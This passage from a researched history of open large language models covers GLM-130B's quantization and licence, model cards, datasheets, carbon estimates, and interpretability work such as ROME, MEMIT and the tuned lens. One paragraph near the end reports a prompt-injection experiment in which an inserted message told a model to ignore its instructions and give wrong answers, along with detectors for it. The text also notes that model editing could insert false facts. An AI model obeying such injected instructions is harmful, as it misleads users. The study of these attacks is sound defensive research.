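The two terms add up to E, so the model's predictions do not change. But training adjusts only the first term, so each correction shrinks to a tenth of its size. Zeng and colleagues report that this removed most of the spikes.

The GLM-130B paper gives DeepNorm much of the credit for stability. The team's own month-by-month timeline makes DeepNorm's role less clear, because training still diverged after the switch to DeepNorm and succeeded once the attention step used 32-bit precision. Testing each remedy separately at full size would have cost too much.

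GLM-130B used FP16, as OPT-175B did, but lost much less time. At the speed Zeng and colleagues report, training needed about 46 uninterrupted days and took 58, so it averaged about 80% of full speed, compared with 53% for OPT. The team knew about BF16, the safer format that BigScience chose, but found that it used about 15% more memory and did not run on older GPUs, which they wanted the model to support.

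### Storing each weight in four bits

GLM-130B's weights fill 260 gigabytes at 16 bits each. The simplest way to fit the model on cheaper hardware is quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Zeng and colleagues quantized the model after training, without adjusting it further.

With four bits, a computer can distinguish only 16 values. The method therefore takes a group of weights, finds the largest in absolute size, and divides the range into equal steps:

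step = largest weight / (2⁴⁻¹ − 1) = largest weight / 7

stored number = weight / step, rounded to the nearest whole number

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.35 and the step is 0.05. A weight of 0.12 divided by the step is 2.4, which rounds to 2. When the model runs, it multiplies the 2 by the step and gets 0.10, which is close to the original weight. If the same group contained one weight of 2.1, the step would be 0.3, and the weight of 0.12 would become 0.4 and round to zero. A few extreme weights can therefore severely reduce the precision of all the others in their group.

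GLM-130B has few outliers in its weights, while BLOOM has many in some of its layers. Storing the weights in four bits lowered GLM-130B's score on LAMBADA from 80.2% to 79.5%, and BLOOM's from 64% to 48% or less, depending on the method. Zeng and colleagues think GLM's blank-filling objective explains the difference, which is plausible but uncertain because the models also differed in design and training text.

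Only the weights are stored in four bits. The intermediate results that pass between layers stay in 16 bits because they contain many extreme values that matter for accuracy, so the program converts each group of weights back to 16 bits just before using it. Some small parts of the model also stay in 16 bits. The model takes up about 70 gigabytes, which fits on four RTX 3090 gaming cards with 24 gigabytes each, or on eight older cards with 11 gigabytes each.

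The team published the compressed version of GLM-130B on August 24, 2022, three weeks after the original. YaLM-100B had fewer parameters but needed about 200 gigabytes of memory in the form Yandex released. Compression also weakens the unintended safeguard of expensive hardware, since four gaming cards are much easier to obtain than the server that OPT-175B needed.

### What the GLM-130B licence says

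The model's developers called its weights "publicly accessible", but for some time people had to apply for them. The download link on Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project page leads to a Google form, and Zeng and colleagues write of "granting model weight to applicants" who had first agreed to the licence. They did not publish how many people applied or whether they turned anyone away. An earlier version of the project page also asked researchers to apply by email for the training code. The current project page, under the developers' zai-org account on GitHub, offers a direct download of the weights.

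The team had itself applied for access to a gated model, Meta's OPT-175B. According to a footnote in its paper, it took the model's test results from Meta's publication because its applications "have not been approved for months". It is unknown whether Meta had refused them or was just slow.

The licence, as ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces it, permits use "solely for your non-commercial research purposes", and the licensor can revoke it. It forbids military and illegal use, as well as any act that may "undermine China's national security and national unity", harm the public interest or infringe people's rights and interests. Chinese law governs the licence, and disputes go to the Haidian District People's Court in Beijing.

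The licence does not define national unity. In Chinese official usage the phrase covers the status of Taiwan, Tibet and Xinjiang, so a political scientist in Taipei who used the model to draft arguments for independence would, on a natural reading, breach the licence. A researcher outside China would face little legal risk from China unless she travelled or worked there, but a Chinese student might well avoid the subject. Meta's licence for OPT also reflected its home government's policy by barring access from countries under a US embargo. That rule depends on the user's location, while the GLM clause can restrict what a researcher writes.

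The ban on commercial use is hard to reconcile with the team's argument for releasing GLM-130B. Zeng and colleagues write that small companies could run the model on their own hardware instead of paying for an API, and train it further on their customer-service records. The licence did not allow companies to do either for business purposes.

Their argument about safety is much the same as EleutherAI's. The team lists telemarketing fraud, political propaganda and harassment as possible abuses, but says it does not anticipate hazardous outputs from its model. The only reasons it gives are the licence and the model's test scores. On CrowS-Pairs, an English stereotype test, GLM-130B scored 65.8, slightly better than GPT-3 and OPT-175B. The team admits that the model may have specifically Chinese biases for which no test existed.

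### Whether withholding kept the technology scarce

The Chinese models support EleutherAI's claim that secrecy could not stop well-funded organisations from building their own. OpenAI refused to publish its weights, but Huawei still trained a 200-billion-parameter model within a year. People who could never train such a model waited two years for one they could download, and American laboratories were only partly responsible, because the Chinese companies with large models also withheld their weights. Models of this size stay unavailable only while every developer able to train them withholds the weights, and by August 2022 Yandex, BigScience and the Tsinghua group had all released theirs.

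The two releases are weaker evidence that other countries could have built such models without American help. Both teams trained on Nvidia A100s using Microsoft's DeepSpeed software. EleutherAI's Pile, which made up about half of GLM-130B's training text, also saved both teams some of the work of collecting English data. Three weeks after GLM-130B came out, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell A100s to China or Russia. That could slow the next model, but it had no effect on weights that people had already downloaded.

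Having 100 billion parameters did not guarantee GPT-3's abilities. YaLM-100B did poorly for its size on the English tests in Stanford's HELM comparison, as one might expect of a model trained mostly on Russian.

Few people in the West paid much attention to either release. In a short thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Yandex opensources 100B parameter GPT-like model*, one reader remarked that YaLM seemed to need 200 gigabytes of GPU memory. Language Log, a linguistics blog hosted at the University of Pennsylvania, introduced GLM-130B by complaining that unexplained abbreviations made its announcement hard for outsiders to understand. Specialists took more interest, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the GLM-130B paper in January 2023.

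Both models were also awkward to use. GLM-130B came in 60 pieces for the team's own software. YaLM's code became so outdated that an outside programmer, BlackSamorez, rewrote it for *HuYaLM 100B* to work with Hugging Face's standard library. The rewrite also made it possible to compress the model.

### From GLM-130B to the later GLM models

GLM-130B had more influence through its successors. In March 2023 its makers introduced ChatGLM, a chatbot based on it, and published a 6-billion-parameter version that ran in 6 gigabytes of graphics memory, which many home computers have. ChatGLM2-6B followed in June with much better test scores.

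The licences loosened more slowly. By July 2023 the terms for ChatGLM-6B no longer restricted use to noncommercial research but kept the national security clause, according to the Tsinghua group's Hugging Face page (THUDM, 2023). The licence for GLM-4-9B, a later model, still forbids military use and endangering "national security and unity". In July 2025 Zhipu, by then trading as Z.ai, released the much larger GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence, which contains no such terms, and it has continued to publish the weights of new GLM models.

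Russian developers were slower to follow up on YaLM-100B, and large open models trained mainly for Russian stayed rare for years. But by July 2026, anyone could download GigaChat 3.5 Ultra, a mixture-of-experts model with 432 billion parameters from the Russian bank Sber, along with checkpoints from its training (Hugging Face's *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*).

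## Model cards, datasheets and carbon reports

Yandex released YaLM-100B without publishing any tests for stereotypes or toxic output, and no rule required such tests in 2022. Developers who wanted to describe a release more fully could follow two published templates, the model card for the model and the datasheet for its training text. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience each used at least one. The same three groups also reported carbon emissions, but no such template existed for these, so their figures are much harder to compare.

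### The questions on a datasheet

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting datasets with sheets like those that list an electronic component's operating characteristics and test results. The reason was that a flaw in the data can spread through a whole AI system. The paper cited three commercial programs that guessed people's gender from photographs. They were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but got up to 33% of darker-skinned women wrong.

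Their questions follow the life of a dataset:

- Motivation: who made it, who paid and what it was for.
- Composition: what it contains, including confidential or offensive material, and whether a reader could identify individual people.
- Collection: how the makers got the data, how much computing and energy that took, and whether the people concerned knew and consented.
- Preprocessing: how the makers cleaned the data and whether they kept the raw version.
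- Uses: which tasks suit the dataset and which do not.
- Distribution: licences, copyrights and export rules.
- Maintenance: who looks after the dataset, how to reach them and how they correct errors.

According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), datasheets have more than fifty questions and are too laborious for documenting large numbers of datasets with limited resources. Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, when they could still change their plans. They opposed filling in datasheets automatically for the same reason.

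The researchers also tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies, then reworded them to discourage yes-or-no answers. The teams tended to avoid the questions on law and ethics when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other sections.

### The model card

Later that year, Gebru also co-wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), which proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. Developers of face recognition and similar systems had often learned of systematic errors only after the people affected complained. A card has nine sections, covering the model, its intended use, the "factors" that affect its performance, the performance measures, the test data, the training data, the test results, ethical questions, and any remaining warnings and advice. The model description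 includes the licence and an address for questions, and the section on use should name unsuitable uses.

The "factors" are the groups of people and the conditions, such as lighting or camera type, that might affect how well the model works. Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for each, because an average can hide a serious failure. Suppose that 90% of the faces in a test are light-skinned, and that a program is right about 99% of those and 65% of the rest. Its overall score is

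0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 65% = 95.6%

which looks excellent. They also asked for results on combinations of groups. Their example was a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discriminatory hiring. The judges noted that the company employed many women and many Black people, but overlooked that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factories.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects toxic comments. Each program has a single task, so its developers can say what counts as an error. Users can give a language model almost any task, which makes its intended uses hard to list and its errors hard to count. Mitchell and colleagues accepted that developers might be unable to describe their training data in full, and in that case asked only for minimal details, such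 as the mix of groups in the data. They did not expect developers to reveal proprietary methods either. This probably made cards easier for companies to adopt, but it let them leave out much of what outside researchers wanted to know.

### What the developers filled in

The table compares the documents for three models and the Pile. Some of Meta's entries come from the OPT paper, whose appendices include a datasheet and a model card.

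| | GPT-J | OPT-175B | BLOOM | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The Pile | List of sources, no download | Languages and their shares, with further documents on the sources | 22 sources, each described |
| Intended use | Generating text from a prompt | Research, especially on responsible AI | Research, text generation, further training | Training large language models |
| Excluded use | Deployment without supervision or moderation; languages other than English | Production and real-world deployment | High-stakes decisions; deliberate harm | None stated |
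| Bias tests | None, only a warning | Several | None at release, only a warning | None |
| Emissions | None | 75 tonnes | "Forthcoming" | None |
| Contact | Email, GitHub or Discord | Authors' email addresses | Project email address | Group email address |

*Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) is most revealing about copyright. It describes Books3, one of the Pile's three collections of books, as a copy of the contents of Bibliotik, a private file-sharing site. Books3 holds 196,640 books and makes up about an eighth of the Pile by size. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao write that it consists almost entirely of copyrighted works, but in their view training on it is fair use under American law. Gebru and colleagues had warned that a datasheet could expose its makers to legal risk. In July 2023, three authors sued Meta over its LLaMA models, which were also trained on Books3,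 and quoted EleutherAI's description of the collection in their complaint.

The same datasheet is weakest on the people in the data. Biderman and colleagues answered "Not applicable" to the question of whether individuals could be identified. Yet the Pile includes half a million Enron emails, and they themselves explain that EleutherAI kept the speakers' names in the European Parliament proceedings. Their answers in the section on law and ethics are among the shortest. They report that nobody notified the people concerned, offered them a way to withdraw consent or assessed the effects on them. The datasheet is dated January 20, 2022, more than a year after EleutherAI published the Pile, so the questions could no longer influence what went into the dataset. Two entries still contain the placeholder "[date]".

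EleutherAI made clear on GPT-J's card that it did not consider the model a finished product. It told users to have a person check or filter the output, because the Pile contains profanity and other abrasive language. The card does not estimate how often the model produces such text, so users could not tell whether checking a sample would be enough.

Meta measured OPT-175B's toxicity and stereotypes, with mostly poor results, and stated on the card that the model was not for real-world deployment. Readers cannot check the datasheet's description against the training text because Meta did not release its combined dataset.

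BigScience published a model card with BLOOM in July 2022. Among the people the model affects, the card includes those whose writing is in the training data and those whom its output describes. Few developers at the time acknowledged these people. The card's main gaps were test results and emissions, which BigScience promised to provide later. Its carbon study followed in November.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people harmed by a model could use its card to seek a remedy. A later review, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), mentions a concern that such documents serve practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. These four documents support that concern. All give some way to get in touch, but someone who found their home address in GPT-J's output would not learn from its card whether EleutherAI could do anything about it.

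### Calculating a model's emissions

Gebru and colleagues included a question about the energy and carbon cost of collecting a dataset, but most of the energy goes into training. The basic calculation has two steps:

energy = number of chips × hours × power per chip

emissions = energy × carbon intensity of the electricity grid

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas released for each unit of electricity. It is high where power stations burn coal and low where they are mostly nuclear or hydroelectric. Analysts convert other gases to the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect and report the sum as tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Some also multiply the energy by a factor, typically between 1.1 and 1.2, to account for the data centre's cooling and other overhead.

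For GPT-NeoX-20B, Black and colleagues reported 66.24 megawatt-hours (MWh), including trial runs and evaluation, and a grid intensity of 0.479 tonnes per MWh:

66.24 × 0.479 ≈ 31.7 tonnes

Their paper nevertheless gives the total as "just under 35" tonnes. This is probably a mix-up of units, since 31.7 metric tonnes equal 34.98 American short tons.

The energy figure itself looks too low. Training took 1,830 hours and the trials and evaluation another 920, so the average power was

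66.24 MWh / 2,750 hours ≈ 24 kilowatts

or about 250 watts for each of the 96 GPUs. The A100 chip has a rated maximum of 400 watts, and chips in a training run usually work close to their limit. At 400 watts the total would be about 51 tonnes, before any allowance for the rest of the servers, the network or cooling. The French supercomputer that trained BLOOM drew roughly 500 watts per chip with all of these included. At that rate, EleutherAI's model would have caused more than 60 tonnes of emissions, about twice the published amount.

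### The 50 tonnes behind BLOOM

*Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model* (Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat, 2023; preprint November 2022) gives the fullest account of the carbon emissions of any of these models. Its estimate includes emissions from manufacturing the hardware and from the power the machines use when idle.

| Source of emissions | How they estimated it | Tonnes |
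|---|---|---|
| Running the chips | 1.08 million GPU-hours × 400 watts × 0.057 tonnes per MWh | 24.7 |
| Idle power | 257 MWh for idle servers, network, storage and cooling, on the same grid | 14.6 |
| Manufacture | 2,500 kg per server and 150 kg per GPU, spread over six years of use | 11.2 |
| Total | | 50.5 |

"Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM" reports how much power the A100 section of the supercomputer drew in different states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling used 27 kilowatts. Switching the servers on but leaving them idle added 64, and training BLOOM added another 109, for a total of 200 kilowatts.

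The running and idle figures probably overlap. For the running chips, the researchers used the rated maximum of 400 watts, or 154 kilowatts for 384 GPUs. Adding the 91 kilowatts of idle power gave 245 kilowatts, more than the 200 they had measured. Using the measured power for the whole run gives about 32 tonnes instead of 39, and reduces the total with manufacture to about 43.

Manufacturing emissions are the least certain part of the BLOOM estimate. Nvidia did not disclose the footprint of its GPUs, so Luccioni and colleagues used an outside estimate of the minimum, and they left out network switches and cooling equipment. *Green500* (2026) included the network, storage and spare parts of a newer cluster and estimated 23 grams per GPU-hour, more than twice the rate that the BLOOM figures imply. The difference matters a great deal on a clean grid, where running a GPU for an hour may emit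 only about 40 grams.

Preparations for BLOOM used more electricity than the final run. Running the chips for all of BigScience's computing produced 66.3 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, of which the final model accounted for 37% and an abandoned model with 104 billion parameters for 23%. Luccioni and colleagues put the workshop's whole footprint at about 124 tonnes, including hardware manufacture and idle power. However, they seem to have added those two items for all the experiments to the final run's 50.5 tonnes. Adding them to the 66.3 tonnes instead would give about 140.

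Using BLOOM also causes emissions. The model ran on 16 GPUs in Google's cloud for about 18 days and answered 230,768 requests, using roughly 4 watt-hours per request and emitting 19 kilograms a day. Most of the electricity went into keeping the model loaded, whether or not anybody was using it. At that rate, one copy would take about three and a half years to emit as much as running the chips did during training. Anyone who downloads open weights can start another copy, and no developer's report would include its emissions.

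### Why the published totals cannot be ranked

Zhang and colleagues put OPT-175B's emissions at 75 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, against 500 for GPT-3 and 380 for Gopher. They estimated that including trial runs and downtime would roughly double OPT's total. BLOOM's figure for running the chips, 25 tonnes, looks like a further threefold improvement. The table shows the basis for each figure. Luccioni and colleagues had to infer some of the entries, and they caution that the accounting methods are not standardised.

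| Model | Energy (MWh) | Tonnes per MWh | Published tonnes | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1,287 with overhead | 0.429 | 500 to 552 | Final run, without or with overhead |
| Gopher | 1,066 | 0.330 | 380 | Final run with overhead |
| OPT-175B | 324 | 0.231 | 75 | Final run without overhead |
| BLOOM | 433 | 0.057 | 25 | Final run without overhead |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 66 | 0.479 | 31.7 | Final run, trials and evaluation |

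BLOOM's total is low because of France's nuclear power stations. By these figures, it used a third more electricity than OPT. Location also explains part of OPT's advantage over GPT-3, since OPT used 3.6 times less energy on a grid that emitted 1.9 times less carbon per unit of electricity. The OPT paper's figures of 500 tonnes for GPT-3 and 380 tonnes for Gopher are not directly comparable, because the Gopher figure includes data-centre overhead and the GPT-3 figure apparently does not.

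The developers also counted time differently. Dividing OPT's 75 tonnes by the carbon intensity of its grid gives about 325 MWh, enough to run 992 GPUs at 400 watts for 34 days. Meta's run lasted 63 days, so the 75-tonne figure seems to leave out almost half of it. BLOOM's GPU-hours cover all 118 days of its run, including the stops. At full power for 63 days, Meta's GPUs would have used 600 MWh and caused about 139 tonnes of emissions, which is an upper limit because stopped GPUs draw less power.

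In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's researchers attempted a fairer comparison. Including data-centre overhead, they calculated 82 tonnes for OPT and 27 for BLOOM. They then applied the average carbon intensity of the American grid, 0.385 tonnes per MWh, to both models, which reversed the order, with about 137 tonnes for OPT and 183 for BLOOM. But their OPT figure assumes a run of about 34 days. Counting all 63 days at full power would make OPT the larger emitter again.

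Emissions estimates for the same model can differ. Le Scao and colleagues report 81 tonnes for BLOOM, while the carbon study reports 50.5. The difference comes from idle power, which Le Scao and colleagues put at 45 tonnes and the carbon study at 14.6. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) reports 220 tonnes, because its method for estimating missing information assumes a different location and electricity mix.

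Energy use is the better basis for comparing how efficiently two groups trained their models, provided that both count the same hours and equipment. Emissions measure a particular run's effect on the climate, and BLOOM's clean electricity is a real advantage on that measure. Luccioni and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish energy, carbon intensity and overhead separately, which would let readers do either calculation.

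### What became of the documents

Both templates became common reference points. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each, and Hugging Face displays a model card on the page of any model that has one. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for grading how open a release is, includes a model card and a data card among its components. Datasheets have become less routine than model cards, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends that organisations refuse any training dataset without one.

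Many model cards contain little detail. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 of them on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least. Models that gained a detailed card had moderately more downloads afterwards, which gives developers some incentive to write one, but not specifically to include unflattering details.

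Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the largest developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. In the first edition, in October 2023, the average was 37. Meta led with 54 for Llama 2, followed by Hugging Face with 53 for BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained further on many tasks. OpenAI scored 48 for GPT-4. The average rose to 58 in May 2024 and fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI 14. Part of the fall may be because the researchers changed some of the questions and added companies. They still found companies least open about training data, computing power and what happens after release.

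Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that regulators can request, including the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must also give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

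The EU AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from writing technical documentation and informing companies that build on their models, as long as the weights and information about the model's design and use are public. The exemption does not cover models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, about thirty times GPT-3's total. The European Commission's guidelines rule out licences limited to noncommercial or research use, so a new model released on OPT's terms would not qualify. It is less clear whether a model under BLOOM's licence, which lists forbidden uses, would qualify.

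An exempt developer does not have to report its energy use to anyone, but it must still publish the summary of its training data. Mitchell and colleagues would have accepted minimal details about training data.

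## Safety and interpretability research on the released models

EleutherAI published model weights mainly so that people could do research with them. In the GPT-NeoX-20B paper, Black and colleagues called this benefit "not hypothetical" and cited seven works on the limits and ethics of language models as research that earlier public releases had made possible. The list is weak evidence that EleutherAI's own releases had this benefit. One of the seven is a blog post about GPT-2, whose weights OpenAI had published itself, and another criticises datasets of images and text. A better test is what researchers did with GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, OPT and BLOOM over the following years, and whether they could have done it without those models.

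### Tracing a fact through a model

Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", a good language model continues with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where in the model that fact is stored. Their method, causal tracing, runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the normal run, they record the list of numbers that the model holds for each token after each layer.
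2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The noise is three times as large as the usual spread of those numbers, so the model tends to lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one recorded list, for one token at one layer, and let the model finish.

They then calculate

effect of the restored list = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

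A large effect means the restored list of activations carries the fact. Meng and colleagues tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI released in 2019. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single list, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers seemed to produce most of this effect. At the same token, they accounted for up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

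From this they inferred that the feed-forward layers retrieve stored information about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies this information to where it is used.

### Rewriting one fact

To test the idea, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact, such as the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris, by altering one matrix, W, in the feed-forward part of a middle layer. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats W as a lookup table that turns a key, the list of numbers representing a subject, into a value, the list representing the information the model has stored about it.

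1. Find the key k. The program puts the subject's name after 50 short random texts, records the numbers that reach W at the last token of the name, and averages them.
2. Find the value v. The program searches for an output of W that would make the model answer "Paris". The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the subject remains a tower.
3. Change W so that it turns k into v and disturbs other entries as little as possible:

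new W = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

C summarises the keys that W normally receives, which Meng and colleagues estimated from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying the new W by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which is v, as intended. For any other key q, the output moves by

(v − Wk) × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

which is small unless q resembles k.

Meng and colleagues wrote CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 false statements to insert into a model. The table gives their results for 2,000 of these in GPT-J. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. The last column shows how often the true answer was still more probable for similar subjects, which an edit should not affect.

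| Method | Edited prompt (%) | Rephrased prompt (%) | Similar subjects unharmed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND, a second network that predicts the edit | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The other methods either taught the model to repeat one sentence or damaged its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. ROME mostly avoided both problems, but its edits had odd consequences. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine, the model generated text crediting him with inventing the first vaccine. Fifteen volunteers found ROME's text more consistent with the inserted fact than text from the limited fine-tuning method, but somewhat less fluent. An edit works in only one direction, so changing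 the model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output about Seattle's landmarks.

Meng and colleagues funded the project partly with an alignment grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. It was the sort of research EleutherAI had hoped for, and it required access to model weights because no API lets users overwrite a model's internal values. But it depended little on EleutherAI's weights, since the tracing and most of the editing experiments in the main paper used GPT-2 XL. Experiments on GPT-J showed that the method also worked in a model four times as large.

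### Ten thousand edits at once

ROME began to fail when the team applied about 32 edits in a row. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed a successor, MEMIT, that changes thousands of facts together. It spreads each change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, and calculates the change to each matrix as

change in W = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the keys of all the new facts, and R contains the differences between their target values and the values W currently produces. ROME fits its one new fact exactly, while MEMIT allows a small error in each new fact to reduce damage to the old ones.

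With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT's three scores were 98.9%, 88.6% and 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times, scored about 50% on each. Fine-tuning inserted the facts almost perfectly but made the model repeat itself. In GPT-NeoX-20B, MEMIT scored 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. GPT-J fit on one 48-gigabyte workstation GPU, while GPT-NeoX-20B needed two. Making 10,000 edits to GPT-J took about seven and a half hours.

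Those edits were made in a single batch, but maintaining a model would require further edits over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) tested this by making up to 2,000 edits to GPT-J in sequence. The model's answers about neighbouring subjects got steadily worse. MEMIT held up longer than ROME and was less likely to destabilise the whole model with a single edit, but its edits did not always work. Editing may therefore suit occasional corrections better than regular updates.

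Other researchers kept building on both methods. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applied ROME to Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, and used one of EleutherAI's later models for comparison. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) tested its method on one of Meta's LLaMA models and on GPT-J, which had been released more than three years earlier.

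This research had motives besides safety. Meng and colleagues suggested that companies could use MEMIT to keep search models up to date with breaking news and warned that a malicious person could use it to insert false information.

### Where a fact seems to be and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues had used causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked whether this choice made sense for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and then tried to overwrite it at nine different layers. They measured the success of an edit by how far it raised the probability, P, of the new false answer:

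success = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

In GPT-J, how strongly tracing linked a fact to a layer did not predict how well editing that layer would work. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between trace strength and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT change, but the edits still worked.

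These numbers alone would overstate the case, because ROME's edits scored above 96% on average at every layer but the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues got similar results with three other editing methods, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and different measures of success. They also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location ought to help most. Across all these tasks, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

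Hase and colleagues suggest that because every layer adds to the same running total, an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where information passes through the model, but not necessarily the best place to edit it. Meng and colleagues had already guessed that any of the middle layers could store any fact, so the finding is partly compatible with their account of how models recall facts. It is a bigger problem for attempts to remove dangerous knowledge by locating and deleting it. Hase and colleagues note that they tested only short English statements and models of up to 6 billion parameters.

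This exchange shows that public weights let researchers check each other's claims, a benefit EleutherAI stressed less than new discoveries. Hase, then a student researcher at Google, could test an academic group's claim on the same model and data without asking permission.

### Reading a model's guess before the last layer

A transformer updates a list of numbers at each layer and converts it into probabilities for the next token only after the last layer. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger applied that conversion to the lists from earlier layers of GPT-2 and found that the predictions gradually improved from layer to layer. The technique, known as the logit lens, seemed to offer a way to view a model's reasoning with little computation.

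The logit lens, which uses a model's final output step to turn its intermediate layers into token predictions, worked much less well on other models than on GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that the method produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 in the larger GPT-Neo. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the last token the model had read. Layers can store the same information in different forms, and the output step suits only the form used by the final layer.

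Belrose and colleagues corrected for this by giving each layer its own translation. If h is the list of numbers at some layer, then

logit lens: final conversion applied to h

tuned lens: final conversion applied to (A × h + b)

where A is a matrix and b a list of numbers, which a short training run adjusts until the early guess matches the model's own final prediction as closely as possible. The training uses the model's predictions as its target, and not the correct answers, so that the lens has no reason to learn facts the model does not use. In a 410-million-parameter model, the researchers also erased the features that mattered most to the lens and found that these mattered to the model too (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.89).

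They then tested whether the lens could help detect tampered prompts. They gave a 12-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a message that told it to ignore its instructions and print a wrong answer. On one set of questions, the message cut the model's accuracy from 67% to zero. A detector trained only on the lens's layer-by-layer guesses for ordinary prompts flagged the tampered ones almost perfectly on five of nine question sets, but did little better than chance on some of the others. An existing method that looks at a single middle layer did as well or better on nearly all nine. The experiment also used one fixed message, whereas real attackers vary theirs. Both detectors read the model's internal numbers, so an outsider could not have built either for GPT-3.

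The logit lens had looked general because people had developed it on GPT-2. Researchers could find its limits only because several groups had published independently trained models.

### Questions that needed the training text

Belrose and colleagues also found that access to a gated model's weights was not always enough. They wanted to fit each lens on text that the developer had held out of training, but Meta had not published that text for OPT, so a member of the OPT team had to help them.

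Public training data made memorisation easier to study. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about 600 passages that GPT-2 had memorised, but they needed OpenAI's help to confirm that the passages came from its training data. With GPT-Neo and GPT-J they could check for themselves, because the Pile was public. They counted a passage as extractable if the model, prompted with the preceding tokens from the training text and always choosing the most likely next token, reproduced it word for word.

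"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" (Carlini et al., 2022) gave EleutherAI's models the first 50 tokens of each sequence in a large sample from the Pile, their training data, and compared the next 50 tokens they generated with the original. GPT-J had memorised at least 1% of its training text, which would be about 8 GiB. Memorisation increased with model size, the number of times a passage occurred in the data and prompt length.

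"Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" also reports that OPT-66B reproduced less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo, a 125-million-parameter model. Meta had removed duplicates from OPT's training data, which may have reduced memorisation. But OPT was also trained on a somewhat different mixture of text, so it might have memorised other passages instead. Without Meta's dataset, researchers outside the company could not tell which explanation was right.

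In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini, showed that such research does not always need an open model. They extracted more than 10,000 memorised passages from ChatGPT through OpenAI's paid service for about $200. To identify the passages, however, they had to assemble several terabytes of web text as a stand-in for OpenAI's training data, and they could confirm only passages that appeared in it.

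Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues (2022) tested whether GPT-J reasons about arithmetic or remembers it. They gave the model sums, multiplications and unit conversions, and counted how often the numbers in each question occurred in the Pile, alone and near one another. GPT-J was much more accurate when the numbers were common, whereas someone who could really multiply would do about as well with 23 as with 24. In some tests, its accuracy was more than 70 percentage points higher on the most common tenth of the numbers than on the least common tenth.

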